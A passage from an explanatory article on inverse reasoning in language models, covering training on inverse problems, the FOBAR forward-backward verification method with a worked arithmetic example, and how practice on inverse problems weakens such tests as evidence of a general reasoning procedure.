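The scores may also have risen because the answers got shorter. Liu and colleagues cut off answers at about 16,000 tokens, so a model that learns to be brief will finish more of them. They didn't train a model on the same amount of forward data with the same reward for brevity, so it isn't clear what the backward solutions contributed. The model based on Qwen3-14B chose the backward mode for 79% of the inverse problems and only 12% of GSM8K, which shows that it learned to tell the types of problem apart, but not that its reasoning after the marker ran backward.

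Computer programs allow training without human-written problems. In Absolute Zero, the method *More* builds on, one model both invents tasks and solves them, and a computer checks the results by running the code. The tasks include output prediction and input prediction, the two tasks in CRUXEval. *More* reports that this training raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's average score on six mathematics collections from 27.5% to 38.4%. *More* adds a choice between short and long reasoning, and its version of the model reached 42.3%.

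The gain in mathematics from practice with programs is striking, but these averages don't separate the effect of the inverse task from that of the forward one. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) uses only the forward task. It trains a model to predict a program's output, with a reward of +1 for a correct prediction and −1 otherwise, so that the model can later simulate the programs it writes for contest problems. Training one model on output prediction alone and another on the same number of tasks, with forward and inverse mixed, would show what the inverse task adds.

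### Checking an answer by recovering a hidden number

Inverse problems can also improve answers without training. A common way to get a more reliable answer is to have a model solve a problem many times and take the most frequent result. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification*, add a second check. Their method, FOBAR, hides a number in the problem, gives the model one of the candidate answers, and asks it for the hidden number. The model should recover that number more often when the candidate is correct than when it is wrong.

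Let $P_F(A)$ be the share of forward solutions that end in answer $A$. Let $Z_A$ be the number of times the model recovers a hidden number when given $A$. If a problem contains several numbers, FOBAR hides each of them in turn and adds up the successes. The share of backward votes for $A$ is

$$P_B(A) = \frac{Z_A + \epsilon}{\sum_{A'} (Z_{A'} + \epsilon)},$$

where the sum runs over all the candidates and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ prevents division by zero. The combined score is

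$$P(A) \propto P_F(A)^{\alpha}\, P_B(A)^{1-\alpha}.$$

Jiang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1/2, which makes this the geometric mean of the two shares, so an answer needs support in both directions.

In their example, the problem is to find the smallest of three consecutive odd numbers that add up to 69. The answer is 21, since 21 + 23 + 25 = 69. Of 40 forward solutions, 16 gave 21 and 24 gave 23, the middle number (69 divided by 3). A simple majority vote would therefore give the wrong answer.

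FOBAR hides the 69 and asks for the sum. Given 21 as the smallest number, the model answered 69 in all ten attempts. Given 23, it computed 23 + 25 + 27 = 75 all ten times, so 23 got no backward votes. The combined scores, before scaling them to add up to 1, are

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{16}{40} \times 1} \approx 0.63 \quad \text{for 21, and} \quad \sqrt{\tfrac{24}{40} \times 10^{-9}} \approx 0.00002 \quad \text{for 23.}$$

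FOBAR therefore chooses 21. The inverse question is easier than the original here because it only requires adding three numbers. This is guess-and-check again, so passing is weak evidence that the model can reverse a calculation.

A wrong answer can also pass this check if the model misreads the problem in the same way both times. Suppose the model overlooks the word "odd". It would answer 22 and still recover the hidden number, because 22 + 23 + 24 = 69. A bad translation can return the original text when translated back for the same reason. Numbers that don't affect the answer are no use for checking either. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, correct candidates led to the hidden number only about twice as often as wrong ones.

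FOBAR's gains over majority voting were modest. Across six collections, it raised GPT-3.5's average accuracy from 86.0% to 87.0% and GPT-4's from 91.6% to 91.9%. Majority voting left GPT-3.5 with 505 wrong answers. In 211 of these, none of the model's attempts had produced the right answer, so no vote could have selected it. FOBAR reduced the other 294 errors to 240.

### How practice weakens the test

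Yu and colleagues released their questions in 2023, and developers have been able to train models on inverse problems since then. This may be one reason strong models in the test by Zhao and colleagues had almost no gap on GSM8K, where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had earlier shown large ones. More reliable reasoning and better test questions could also explain the change, and outsiders can't separate these causes without seeing the training data.

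Training a model on inverse problems makes a pass on an inverse test weaker evidence that it has a general procedure, because practice can also teach it a surface mapping for the inverse. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model with a general procedure passes an unfamiliar inverse test 80% of the time, while a model with only a surface mapping passes 10% of the time. Someone who initially thought the two kinds of model equally likely should be 89% confident after a pass that the model has the procedure. If practice raises the pass rates to 95% and 60%, that confidence should be only 61%.

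However, practice can make a failure more informative, because unfamiliarity with inverse problems is no longer a possible cause. With these figures, before practice a model that relies on the surface mapping is 4.5 times as likely to fail as one that doesn't, and after practice it is eight times as likely.

Some tests have already lost part of their value in this way. *More* describes both CRUXEval tasks as "in-distribution", meaning that its training included tasks of the same kind. A high score on input prediction from a model trained on such tasks shows that the training worked, but not that the model can reverse a task it has only practised forward. The 300 problems from Liu and colleagues have the same limitation, since they cover the same three types as the study's training questions.

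A better test would use a kind of inverse problem that the model hasn't practised. For example, researchers could train a model on problems with hidden numbers, then give it the fruit problem with the word "twice" hidden instead. They could compare its performance with that of a model that had practised the same number of forward problems.
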